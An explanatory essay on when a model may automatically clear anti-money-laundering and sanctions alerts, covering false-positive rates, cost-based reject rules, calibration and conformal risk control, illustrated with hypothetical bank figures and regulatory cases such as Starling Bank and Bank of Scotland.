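# Which compliance cases a model may clear without human review

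## What it means to clear a compliance case

Money laundering is the process of hiding the criminal origin of money. The money usually has to pass through a bank or similar firm, so governments require financial institutions to identify their customers, monitor their accounts and report suspected crime to the authorities. In the United States, the central law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Institutions there file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. About 12,000 American institutions filed 2.75 million SARs in 2019, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020).

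No institution has the staff to look at every payment, so software picks out a small part of the activity. It raises alerts, each of which marks a customer, payment or name for a closer look. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. Clearing an alert means closing it with no further action, and until recently a person nearly always did that. In automatic clearing, a system closes the alert without a person looking at that case.

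### The life of an alert

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant usually deposits about $4,000 in cash a week, but one week in July makes four cash deposits of $9,500 on four different days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting cash into smaller sums to avoid that report is called structuring. Banks use rules to detect it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners share, gives cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000 as an example of what a filter might catch. The restaurant's deposits would trigger an alert under such a rule. At another bank, the alert might come from a machine-learning model that scores every customer and flags those whose score passes a cut-off.

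A first reviewer then looks for an ordinary explanation. Many banks call this step Level 1 and the deeper review after it Level 2, terms also used by the trade news site The Paypers (2026). If the restaurant is in a seaside town and last July looked the same, the reviewer writes a short comment and closes the alert. If nothing in the file explains the cash, the reviewer escalates the alert, passing it on for fuller investigation.

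The investigator also has the other accounts, public sources, and the customer due diligence file, which records who the customer is, what they do and what risk they pose. Several alerts may become one case. The findings then go to one person or a committee for the final decision on whether to file a SAR. The bank does not have to prove a crime. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* says Dutch banks must file when they cannot reasonably exclude money laundering or terrorist financing. FFIEC calls the American decision "an inherently subjective judgment". A US bank that finds the activity suspicious normally has 30 days to file, and it must not tell the customer.

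FinCEN estimates that it takes 20 minutes to consider whether a case merits a first SAR and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file one. It gave no estimate for the earlier steps of running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and building cases, because it lacked the data. Automatic clearing happens during alert review, which is therefore one of the steps with the least public evidence.

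### Sanctions matches and new customers

Sanctions screening starts from names instead of behaviour. Governments publish lists of people and companies that institutions may not do business with, and software compares customers and the parties to payments with those lists. Because spellings vary, the software measures how similar the names are. Teaching slides by Osterrieder (2026) give illustrative bands for Jaro-Winkler, a common similarity measure: a score of 0.92 or more is a near-certain match, 0.80 to 0.92 goes to a reviewer, and anything lower counts as no match.

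The slides compare RASHID with RASHEED. The measure averages three fractions: the letters of the first name that match a letter in the second (5 of 6), the letters of the second that match one in the first (5 of 7), and the matched letters that are in the same order (all of them). The average is 0.85, and a bonus for the four identical opening letters raises it to 0.91, so the pair goes to a reviewer. Osterrieder counts six shared letters instead of five and gets 0.97, which makes a doubtful match look nearly certain.

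The reviewer of a name match has to decide only whether the customer is the person on the list, which is a narrower question than the restaurant's reviewer faces. A date of birth or passport number often settles it. True matches are also very rare. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study of 19 large US banks by their trade association, the Bank Policy Institute, reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks had found no true matches among their customers. The study's summary does not make clear whether this is a share of names screened or of alerts raised, which would make a great difference. But a miss is more serious here, because a sanctions filter is meant to stop a forbidden payment before it leaves, whereas Dutch banks monitor transactions after the money has moved.

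Onboarding, the acceptance of a new customer, differs again because there is little or no behaviour to examine. The institution checks identity, ownership and sanctions lists and gives the customer a risk rating. Clearing the case means opening the account, and the rating then influences how closely the institution watches the customer for years. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report from the Singaporean bank OCBC that money mules, whose accounts receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud, often look like ordinary customers at first.

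The ratings can be poor. McKinsey's *The investigator centered approach to financial crime* describes a large North American bank where experts rechecked the output of a typical rating model. They found that 72 of every 100 customers rated high-risk were not high-risk, and that 57 of every 100 rated medium or low were. A consultancy picked this one bank to illustrate a problem, but the second figure weighs against clearing customers just because they have low ratings.

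### How many alerts are false

An alert on activity that turns out to be harmless is a false positive. The usual estimate is that at least nine in ten alerts are false positives. In the report by The Paypers, the software company FIS cites research from 2023 that puts the share at 90% to 95%. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, repeat an older estimate of 95% to 98%. McKinsey says banks act on only one or two alerts in a hundred. Reports repeat figures like these from one another, and some of the firms that quote them sell products meant to reduce false positives.

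Actual counts are scarcer, but they also show that few alerts lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 SARs, or four for every hundred alerts. The software vendor Napier AI recounts an example from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress: a community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine SARs.

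Part of the spread comes from two meanings of "false". Some people count only the alerts that the first reviewer closed, while others count every alert that did not end in a SAR. FinCEN cites the same 2018 study for the figure that 42% of escalated alerts led to a SAR. If 4% of all alerts end in a SAR, then between 9% and 10% got past first review. The false-positive share is then about 90% if it includes only alerts closed at first review, and 96% if it includes every alert that did not end in a SAR. These estimates are rough because the alert count covers only money laundering while the SAR count includes fraud, and because one SAR can cover several cases.

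OCBC is a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues found that analysts there confirmed 61% of the alerts from the old rules for money mules and 89% of those from a new model. But money mules are a narrower target than money laundering in general, and OCBC raises few alerts (211 a month under the rules, 302 with the model). Any bank can lower its false-positive share by flagging only the most obviously suspicious activity. The share also varies with the type of business. A survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EY, 2018) found a growing gap between retail and corporate banking in how often alerts became SARs, and no overall improvement since 2014.

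For broad rule-based monitoring, the evidence supports a false-positive rate of roughly 90% to just over 99%, but no single figure in that range deserves much trust. These figures also count alerts that reviewers judged to be false, and those judgments are hard to check. Gerlings and Constantiou note that banks rarely learn what became of the SARs they filed, and banks have even less chance of learning whether they were right to close an alert. An unknown number of the "false" alerts are cases that someone cleared but should have escalated.

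### Four ways to escape human eyes

A payment can go unexamined because it never raised an alert. Managers set the alert thresholds, and payments below them pass without review. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report all potentially illicit transactions, but it warns against filters with obvious gaps, such as a structuring rule that flags only daily cash above $10,000 even though structurers stay just under that amount. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week and its analysts can investigate about 100, so at least 199 of every 200 scored cases get no human review.

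Institutions have never had a person look at everything, so automatic clearing can't be rejected just because it departs from that standard. A bank that raises its cash alert threshold from $10,000 to $12,000 in effect clears every alert that would have fallen between the two, without recording each one. But an alert has already matched a pattern that the bank considers worrying, so crime should be more likely than in activity that triggers no alert, and the bank will find it harder to explain afterwards why nobody looked.

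Suppression is less visible. When a customer shares a name with someone on a sanctions list and a reviewer establishes that they are different people, the bank tells its system to stop flagging that pair. In transaction monitoring, a bank may mute a rule for a customer whose last alert had a good explanation. A person reviewed the original alert, but the risk is that the decision stays in force after the facts change, such as when a customer's business gets a new owner or the list entry gets a new alias.

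In automatic closing, a model closes alerts that have already been raised. Dutch banks train "triage models" on past alerts and their outcomes. According to the Dutch Banking Association, the model estimates the probability that a new alert is a true hit, the system closes alerts below a set probability, and staff then check a random selection of them. Gerlings and Constantiou followed a European bank that tested such a system on alerts from its simpler rules. Investigators' workload fell by about 20%. The investigators never saw the closed alerts, but a dedicated team reviewed them during the test. Unlike raising the alert threshold, automatic closing leaves a list of closed alerts that the bank can sample.

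The same bank also tried showing the model's score to its investigators and leaving the decision to them. One investigator said that the priority label "influences me quite a bit", and the researchers concluded that investigators put less effort into reviewing cases with low scores. Their evidence is from interviews, and nobody timed the reviews. In the extreme case, a person approves the machine's recommendation without reading it, and the file records a human decision even though the person did not make one. Products like the one FIS now sells, in which an AI agent prepares the case and an analyst must confirm every closure, depend on analysts not doing this.

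### The argument and a hypothetical bank

People who build compliance software tend to agree on which decisions to leave to machines. In FinTech Global's *What decisions can machines be allowed to make?*, a 2026 round-up of views mostly from vendors, Jean Voigt of IMTF gives machines the repetitive, low-risk decisions with clearly defined patterns, and gives people those that need judgement, accountability or the interpretation of rules.

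1. Some cases carry low measured risk.
2. The institution can trust the data on those cases.
3. Human review adds little there.
4. Those cases need no ethical judgement.
5. Therefore a model may clear them without a person looking.

The first four premises have to hold for the same cases. A new customer may score low simply because the bank knows almost nothing about them, which makes the first premise true and the second false. The third premise compares the model with tired reviewers, so it depends as much on their performance as on the model's. The fourth is the most open to dispute. If the decision to file a SAR is subjective, the first review may be partly subjective too, though checking whether a restaurant took in as much cash last July seems closer to looking up a fact than making a judgement. Alex Mercer of Zeidler Group, in the same round-up, would drop the fourth premise and let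 a firm automate any compliance decision if it is willing to accept the consequences of mistakes. Even if all four premises hold, the law may require a person to make the decision.

A hypothetical bank raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 200 deserve escalation and 9,800 are harmless, a false-positive share of 98%. People currently review all of them. A model now scores each alert, and the proposal is to let it clear the 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts and leave the other 4,000 to the reviewers.

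If the model chose its 6,000 alerts at random, they would include on average 120 of the 200 that matter, so it has to do much better than chance to be useful. We assumed the figure of 200 for this example. A real bank would find it hard to measure how much better than chance the model does, because it knows only how many alerts its reviewers chose to escalate.

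## What "low risk" means for a single case

The argument for automatic clearing starts from cases with low measured risk, but people in compliance use "low risk" to mean at least three things: that the customer is unlikely to be involved in crime, that a particular alert is unlikely to deserve escalation, or that wrongly clearing the alert would do little harm. An alert can be low-risk in one sense and high-risk in another, so a bank has to know which risk it is measuring.

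### Customer, alert and consequence

Regulators want businesses to spend less effort on safer customers. AUSTRAC (2026), Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator, wrote in May that it does not expect businesses to apply equally strict controls to every customer. It wants them to consider simplified due diligence, a lighter version of the usual customer checks, where the risk allows.

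A customer's risk rating covers years, while an alert covers a few days. Suppose a retired teacher has held the same account for 20 years, and the bank rightly rates her low-risk. A thief gets her password and, in one afternoon, uses the account to receive $9,000 from three strangers and send it abroad. Her rating is still correct, but it doesn't cover what the thief does. Conversely, a currency exchange shop is a high-risk customer because it handles so much cash, but if its rent payment raises an alert because the landlord has changed banks, the alert is almost certainly harmless.

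A general belief that risk is low can also keep people from looking for suspicious activity. When AUSTRAC examined why the Australian branches of foreign banks reported so little of it, it found that many held an entrenched view that their business carried a low risk of money laundering. It also found weaknesses in controls and reporting that criminals could exploit.

The harm a mistake could do is separate from its probability, and terrorist financing shows this best. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standards against money laundering, reports in its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) that self-funded individuals carried out the vast majority of recent ethnically or racially motivated attacks. They often used things they already owned, or something as easy to get as a car. Their spending rarely differs from normal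 transactions, so there are often few or no red flags, and police find most of the useful financial information after the attack. AUSTRAC's *Terrorism financing update 2026* describes the same pattern of small, scattered payments that look like ordinary shopping. Any one payment of $80 is very unlikely to be linked to terrorism, but missing one that is could lead to deaths.

AUSTRAC makes a similar distinction for charities. It says the overall risk of terrorism financing in Australia's non-profit sector is limited, but any misuse could still have substantial consequences. It adds that much of what legitimate charities do, such as sending money overseas, can resemble the warning signs.

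A customer may have the same name as someone on a sanctions list but be 30 years younger. The match is almost certainly false, but if it is true, the bank breaks the law with the first payment it lets through. As with the $80 payment, a real problem is unlikely but would be serious. However, a reviewer can settle the name match within a minute by checking the date of birth, whereas nothing in the bank's files may distinguish the terrorist's purchase from anyone else's. Whether to clear an alert without review therefore depends on how likely a problem is, how serious it would be to miss it, and how likely a reviewer is to catch it.

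### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow worked out how to combine probability and cost for pattern-recognition systems, such as a machine that reads handwritten digits. The machine can guess at a smudged digit or reject it, which in practice means handing it to a person. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for rejecting and shows how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with a version in which errors and rejections have separate costs, and the machine should reject when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of rejecting.

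For alerts, guessing corresponds to automatic clearing and rejecting to human review. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p, the probability that the case deserves escalation
- r, the cost of a review
- h, the share of such cases that a reviewer catches
- M, the cost of a miss, compared with catching the case

If the system clears the alert, the expected loss is pM. If a person reviews it, the bank pays r, and because the reviewer overlooks a share 1 − h of the cases that matter, an expected loss of p(1 − h)M remains. Clearing is the cheaper option when

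pM < r + p(1 − h)M

Subtracting p(1 − h)M from both sides leaves phM < r. The left side is now the loss that a review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs. Dividing by hM gives the rule:

**clear when p < r/(hM)**

Suppose a review costs $25, reviewers catch 80% of the cases that matter, and a miss costs $50,000. These values are invented but plausible. The limit is then 25/(0.8 × 50,000), which is 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. If a miss costs $5 million, the limit falls to one in 160,000. The table also covers reviewers who catch almost nothing.

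| Cost of a miss | Limit if reviewers catch 80% | Limit if reviewers catch 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 20 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 200 |
| $5 million | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

In the right-hand column, worse reviewers let the bank clear more alerts because a review that finds nothing wastes money, however terrible the crime. If FATF is right that payments like the $80 one carry few or no red flags, sending them all to reviewers would cost a great deal and stop very few attacks. The bank would do better to spend the money on information that makes reviewers useful, such as police intelligence. But this logic could also reward neglect, because a bank that gives its reviewers four minutes and poor data will measure a low h, which will then appear to justify clearing more alerts. So h should describe a properly done review, whatever the bank's current reviewers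 achieve.

Under this rule, whether a person should review sanctions alerts depends on an ambiguous statistic. The American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study reported a median true-match rate of four in ten million, which may be a share of alerts or of all the names the banks screened. If it is a share of alerts, a $25 review is worth its cost only if a miss costs more than $78 million. If it is a share of names, and one name in a thousand raises an alert, then one alert in 2,500 is a true match. That is 64 times the limit for a $5 million miss, so a person should review every alert that a date of birth or passport number has not already settled.

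*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule doesn't require an exact value of p, only which side of the limit it is on. If the limit for accepting an answer is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps less in alert clearing, because the limit is so close to zero. A model that can't distinguish 0.03% from 0.3% can't be used to apply a limit of 0.0625%, even though both numbers look like "almost never".

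*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that people usually don't know the error costs either. How far a bank can trust its estimate of p depends on its data and model. The error costs depend on what the bank values, so better data alone will not settle them.

### Groups hidden in an average

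A 0.05% probability that an alert deserves escalation means that about one in 2,000 of the alerts that look the same to the bank deserves it. The percentage describes that group, since the restaurant owner who deposited $9,500 four times is either splitting cash to avoid a report or not. It therefore depends on which alerts the bank treats as the same.

The hypothetical bank wants its model to clear 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly alerts. Suppose that 5,000 of them each have a 0.01% chance of being a case that matters, and the other 1,000 each have a 0.25% chance. Perhaps the 1,000 come from new customers, whose scores are low only because the bank knows so little about them. In an average month, the larger group contains 0.5 cases that matter and the smaller group contains 2.5, for a total of three in 6,000, or 0.05%.

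This compares very well with the 120 that a random choice would have included. The average is also below the limit of 0.0625%, so the whole batch passes, even though the smaller group is at four times the limit.

Reviewing all 6,000 alerts would cost $150,000 a month and catch 2.4 cases, worth $120,000 at $50,000 each. Clearing everything would therefore leave the bank $30,000 better off than reviewing everything. But these totals combine two groups with different risks. Once someone has separated them, reviewing the smaller group is an easy decision, because reviewing those 1,000 alerts costs $25,000 and prevents $100,000 of losses. Clearing only the other 5,000 leaves the bank $105,000 better off than reviewing everything.

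The remedy is to apply the limit to each recognisable group. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class of data gives a better balance between errors and rejections than Chow's single threshold. Those classes are the categories a classifier sorts things into, so the result does not transfer directly to groups of customers. But the same reasoning applies to them, because a model's errors are rarely the same size everywhere.

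If a bank keeps dividing its customers into smaller groups, it eventually can't check whether each group is above or below the limit. For example, it could split new customers into students, migrants and small firms, then split each of those again, until a group has 40 alerts a month and would take years to produce one case that matters. Small groups with no track record are therefore poor candidates for automatic clearing, even if their scores are low.

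Averages can also mislead about M. Suppose that out of 1,000 misses, 999 cost $10,000 each and one costs $40 million because it leads to a scandal, a huge fine or an attack. The average is almost $50,000. A bank that has studied 100 past misses has about a 90% chance of having seen no $40 million miss. If it has seen none, it will put M at $10,000 and set a limit of 0.3125%, which is five times too high. Even the group of 1,000 at 0.25% passes under that limit.

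### Who sets the cost of a miss

Many banks will never write M down. They will instead choose a share of alerts for the model to clear, say 60%, based on how much work they want to save. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* similarly avoids the need for costs by limiting the share of cases that a system may reject. But choosing a share still implies a cost. If the hypothetical bank lets its model clear the group at 0.25%, it is acting as if a miss cost no more than $12,500, the value of M at which a $25 review of those alerts breaks even. Quite possibly, nobody at the bank would defend that figure if they saw it.

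A bank that does choose M will naturally start with its own losses. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) shows what one miss cost a British bank. OFSI, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, is the part of the UK Treasury that enforces sanctions. In February 2023, a person under British sanctions opened an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, with a passport that spelled the name slightly differently from the sanctions list. The sanctions screening system raised no alert, but another system flagged the customer as a politically exposed person, meaning someone with a prominent public role or close to someone who has one. A reviewer began looking at that alert two weeks after the account opened and found out about the sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. Of the £76,000 that reached the account,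 £75,000 arrived in the four days after that review began.

This case helps in thinking about M, but it is not evidence against automatic clearing, because no model cleared a sanctions alert and a person made the second mistake. The bank processed payments of £77,383, and OFSI fined it £160,000, half of what it would have imposed if the bank had not reported itself. The bank also had to pay for investigations and new controls. None of these sums measures the harm to the purpose of the sanctions. OFSI counted it against the bank that the payments had weakened the restrictions on the customer, but did not give that harm a monetary value.

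The bank's own M also depends on how likely the authorities are to discover a miss. If the bank expects a fine of $200,000 and thinks they will discover one miss in four, its expected loss is $50,000, the value in the example. If the same miss also costs fraud victims $450,000 and their losses count, M is $500,000 and the limit falls from one in 1,600 to one in 16,000. A bank that counts only its own losses would therefore set its limit ten times too high.

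In FinTech Global's round-up, Alex Mercer of Zeidler Group leaves this choice to the firm, which he thinks may automate any decision if it is prepared to bear the consequences of errors. He rejects a universal list of safe decisions and expects firms to automate less as the consequences of being wrong grow. This is close to the cost rule, in which a larger M lowers the limit. As a practical test, he suggests that a task a firm would happily outsource is probably closer to full automation than most people admit, while one it reserves for senior officers and committees should stay with people for now.

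His view is useful because it makes firms think about consequences, which a list of approved tasks doesn't. But the firm doesn't bear all of those consequences. The teacher whose account a thief used did not agree to the bank's appetite for risk, and neither did the people whose money passed through the account. Stephen Lovell of Vixio, in the same round-up, argues that compliance exists primarily to protect customers from harm. On that view, a firm's willingness to bear the consequences of its mistakes can't be enough to make a decision safe.

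Mercer could answer that fines exist to move the victims' losses onto the bank. If every miss brought a fine equal to the harm it caused, the bank's M would be the right one, and its willingness to accept the consequences would be a good test. In practice, authorities never hear of many misses, and fines don't necessarily match the harm. OFSI could not have fined Bank of Scotland more than £1 million, whatever the harm. So someone concerned with the victims' losses, such as a regulator, needs to have a say in setting M or at least see it.

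Areg Nzsdejan, who runs the compliance software company Cardamon, asks whether a machine can own a decision that carries even a 0.01% chance of a mistake leading to a serious breach or criminal liability. If a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, a $25 review of such a decision is worthwhile under the cost rule once the mistake would cost more than $312,500. The review would still leave a 0.002% chance of such a mistake. Nzsdejan is mainly concerned with who can take responsibility, not with how many mistakes there are.

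### Whether a legal duty can have a price

A more basic objection to the rule is that the law doesn't let banks weigh their duties against the cost of carrying them out. Under FATF's standard on suspicious transactions, the duty to report should be direct and mandatory, and should apply whatever the amount. If a bank suspects a $300 transfer, it can't skip the report on the grounds that filing would cost more than $300.

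The rule does not have to permit that, however. It covers whether to pay for a closer look at an alert before anyone has formed a suspicion. Every bank already makes such decisions when it sets alert thresholds and chooses how many reviewers to hire, and AUSTRAC's statement that controls should vary with risk would make no sense if banks were not allowed to. A bank can reasonably consider cost when deciding how closely to look, but not when deciding what to do about something it has already found.

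An alert lies somewhere between the two, because the bank already holds information that may amount to grounds for suspicion. OFSI held that Bank of Scotland had reasonable cause to suspect a breach from the day its reviewer found the information, even though the reviewer misunderstood it. A person made that error, and it is less clear how an authority would treat information that only a model had processed. But if a model closed an alert when the file contained clear evidence of a crime, the bank would have trouble arguing that human review was too expensive.

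Sanctions rules are even stricter. The British rules impose strict liability, so OFSI can fine a bank without showing that the bank knew or suspected anything. Paying a fine does not make a forbidden payment legal, and a bank whose records showed that it had budgeted for fines could expect harsher treatment the next time. This suggests that a bank should first exclude alerts with specific evidence of a crime or an unresolved sanctions match from its clearable class, the written description of the cases that a system may clear automatically. It should do so whatever a review costs, and apply the cost rule only to the remaining alerts.

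### The cost of escalating too much

The rule as it stands counts the staff time a review takes but leaves out the harm done when a reviewer escalates a harmless alert. That harm includes a fuller investigation, perhaps a useless SAR, and sometimes an innocent customer who has to explain themselves or loses an account. Leaving it out encourages escalation whenever there is doubt, which the uncertainty in M already makes tempting.

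If reviewers wrongly escalate a share f of harmless alerts, and each wrong escalation costs E, a review costs about r + fE, since nearly all the alerts in question are harmless. The limit then becomes (r + fE)/(hM). For example, if reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts at $500 each, the average review costs $25 more and the limit doubles to about 0.125%. The hypothetical bank's smaller group, at 0.25%, would still need human review.

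As with M, part of E falls on people outside the bank, because the authorities have to read what banks send them. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity reports* reports that Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, said the agency did not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports that were full of data but had little value as intelligence. She warned that banks might be filing large numbers of them just to avoid penalties, and that more data creates a noise problem. According to unnamed industry sources, AUSTRAC officials had met several banks to urge more careful use of AI and had privately reprimanded a major one.

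AUSTRAC's *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing it prepared for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, is firmer evidence that this is the agency's policy. It records an offer to the Treasurer and the Minister for Finance to have businesses focus their reporting on high-risk, high-impact areas and send fewer reports that contribute little to intelligence.

Miller was talking about AI that writes reports, and AUSTRAC has not said that banks should let AI close alerts. Still, her warning is a reason to doubt that escalation is the safe choice. A bank that files a worthless report protects itself but leaves the agency's analysts less time for the reports that matter. The incentives to escalate too much and to clear too much both arise because the bank weighs the consequences for itself and not those for others.

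AUSTRAC also objects to underreporting. In a campaign on wealth management, it found that 98% of the businesses had filed no reports in 2025 and that three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total, a level of reporting it called alarmingly low. A bank that uses a model to cut its escalations can therefore claim to be helping the agency only if it knows that the reports it no longer sends would have been worthless.

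## Confidence in the data and in the model

The cost rule for clearing an alert requires p, the probability that the alert deserves escalation. A model calculates p from whatever records it receives, so the bank has to check that the records are complete, current and about the right customer, and separately that the model estimates p correctly from them. The model's score doesn't help with the first check, because a wrong or half-empty record can get an extremely low score.

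### When the record is wrong

For five and a half years, Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, checked its customers against only about 1% of the people on the UK sanctions list. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, traces the fault to a setting that dated from July 2017. The setting limited the check to listed people with UK citizenship or residence, who were 39 of the 3,088. From July 2022 to the end of January 2023, the system raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers. After correcting the setting, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts. At least one person under sanctions had opened an account. The FCA fined the bank £29 million for the screening failure and for taking on high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling Bank (2024) fully accepted the findings.

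If Starling had used a model to estimate each customer's probability of being under sanctions, the estimate could have been close to zero and correct for the 39 people customers were compared against, but it would have left out the other 3,049. More careful reviewers would not have found the fault either, since they had no alerts to read for seven months. Comparing the number of names in the system with the number on the sanctions list would have exposed it, as would testing the system with a few sanctioned names. The FCA found no record of any such testing and no figures on how many alerts the system was raising. The FCA had also told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening only against people with known links to the UK.

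Old data causes similar trouble. Starling screened its customers once every 14 days, so someone who joined the list the day after a screening could keep using an account for almost two weeks. In 2022 the bank found that another control, which should have stopped people it had removed over financial crime concerns from returning, had failed to update. As a result, 294 of them had opened new accounts, including 161 who had been the subject of a SAR.

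A complete and current list doesn't help if the software can't match the customer to it. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested this with 1,200 fictional customers based on people on the UK and EU lists, with their names written as a Turkish bank might record them. Name-matching software found every exact name but only 69% of Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second matching method raised that to 74%. Without the second method, the software missed 6.9% of the listed people across all types of name, about three times the share that the worst AI model in the study later cleared by mistake.

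Doubts about the data can quickly outweigh a good score. Suppose the model gives an alert a probability of 0.01%, which is correct if the record is correct. A share q of such records are wrong, and a wrong record tells the bank nothing except that there is an alert. At the hypothetical bank, 2% of all alerts deserve escalation, so the real probability is

(1 − q) × 0.01% + q × 2%

If 1% of the records are wrong, this probability is 0.03%, three times the model's figure. If 5% are wrong, it is 0.11%, well above the 0.0625% limit that applied when a miss cost $50,000. It crosses that limit when about one record in 38 is wrong. A bank whose records are worse than that shouldn't let a model clear these alerts without human review, however good the model is.

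### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. About 5% of the alerts to which it gives a 5% probability should deserve escalation. The table shows invented test results for 100,000 alerts, ten months' worth at the hypothetical bank.

| Model's probability | Alerts | Cases expected | Cases found | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 60,000 | 30 | 90 | 0.15% |
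| 1% | 25,000 | 250 | 240 | 0.96% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | 490 | 4.9% |
| 24% | 5,000 | 1,200 | 1,180 | 23.6% |

The bank should test the model's calibration within the band it plans to clear, because the overall figures can look excellent even when the model is wrong there. Overall, the model predicts 1,980 cases that matter and there are 2,000, and the average gap between the predicted and actual shares is only 0.1 percentage points. But in the lowest band, which the bank wants to clear, cases that matter are three times as common as predicted. The model predicts a share of 0.05%, which is under the limit of 0.0625%, but the true share is 0.15%, more than twice the limit.

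Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. One that gave every alert a probability of 2% would be perfectly calibrated at this bank, but it would be no help in choosing which alerts to clear. The table also depends on knowing which alerts actually deserved escalation, and a bank's recorded outcomes can be biased.

### Deciding or deferring

Selective prediction is the modern name for Chow's idea of a machine that hands doubtful cases to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design. The model gives each case an uncertainty score, and the system decides cases at or below a threshold chosen by the operator and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is its average error on those cases.

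For alerts, the score can be the probability in the table above. The next table shows what happens to the same 100,000 alerts as the bank raises the threshold for clearing them.

| Clear alerts up to | Coverage | Missed cases | Share of cleared alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 60% | 90 | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 85% | 330 | 0.39% | 0.33% |
| 5% | 95% | 820 | 0.86% | 0.82% |

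Raising coverage from 60% to 85% saves 25,000 reviews but adds 240 missed cases, or about one miss for every 104 reviews saved. At $25 each, those 104 reviews would cost $2,600, far less than the $50,000 cost of a miss.

The last two columns can lead to very different conclusions when coverage is low. If a system clears only 1,000 of 100,000 alerts and gets 50 of them wrong, its misses are 0.05% of all alerts but 5% of the alerts it cleared. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend the measure over all cases for someone with a fixed limit on total errors, and the measure over decided cases for someone who wants only low-risk cases decided automatically. Automatic clearing needs the second measure because the cost rule sets a limit for each alert the system clears.

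### What conformal risk control guarantees

A bank can pick a threshold from such a table by eye. Conformal risk control picks it by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, state the rule for many kinds of error, and for missed cases it becomes quite simple. The bank takes n past alerts that it did not use to train the model and whose correct outcomes it knows. It then chooses the highest threshold at which

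**(missed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α**

Here α is the highest rate of missed cases that the bank will accept. With 9,999 past alerts and an α of 0.05%, the left side may be at most 5 in 10,000, so the threshold may let through up to four missed cases. This guarantees that the chance of the next alert being a missed case is at most 0.05% on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

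The proof assumes the new alert is of the same kind as the old ones. If so, it is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 alerts in the combined set. The formula adds 1 to count the new alert as a miss in advance, so at most five of the 10,000 are misses even in the worst case. The method also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the error, which is true here because it can only clear fewer alerts.

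Small values of α require a lot of data. For a rate of one in 160,000, the bank needs 159,999 alerts with known outcomes before it can use the formula to clear anything. The hypothetical bank would have to review every alert properly for 16 months to get that many.

The guarantee also covers the miss rate across all alerts, including those that go to people. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that conformal risk control does not bound the error among accepted cases. If a system clears a tenth of all alerts, a guarantee of 0.05% overall allows a miss rate of up to 0.5% among the alerts it clears, eight times the cost rule's limit. Bai and Jin's method can bound the rate among cleared alerts directly. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the guarantees of conformal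 prediction, the older method behind this one, have an unclear relationship to what decision makers want.

An average can hide failures on rare cases too. At the hypothetical bank, a system that clears every alert is right 98% of the time, so it would meet a 95% accuracy target while missing every alert that should not be cleared. Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, avoid this by setting separate thresholds for illicit and normal transactions, so that each group has its own guarantee. They tested the method on five million synthetic transactions, 0.1% of them illicit. When a transaction could plausibly be either, the system kept both labels, and the transaction would go to a person for review.

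With a target of 99%, between 12% and 30% of transactions kept both labels, depending on the model. These were ordinary transactions, not alerts, and no bank could review 12% of its payments. The best detector kept the illicit label on only 97.7% of illicit transactions, short of the target. These figures need caution, because the paper reports an overall success rate for that detector that is higher than its rate for either group, which is impossible.

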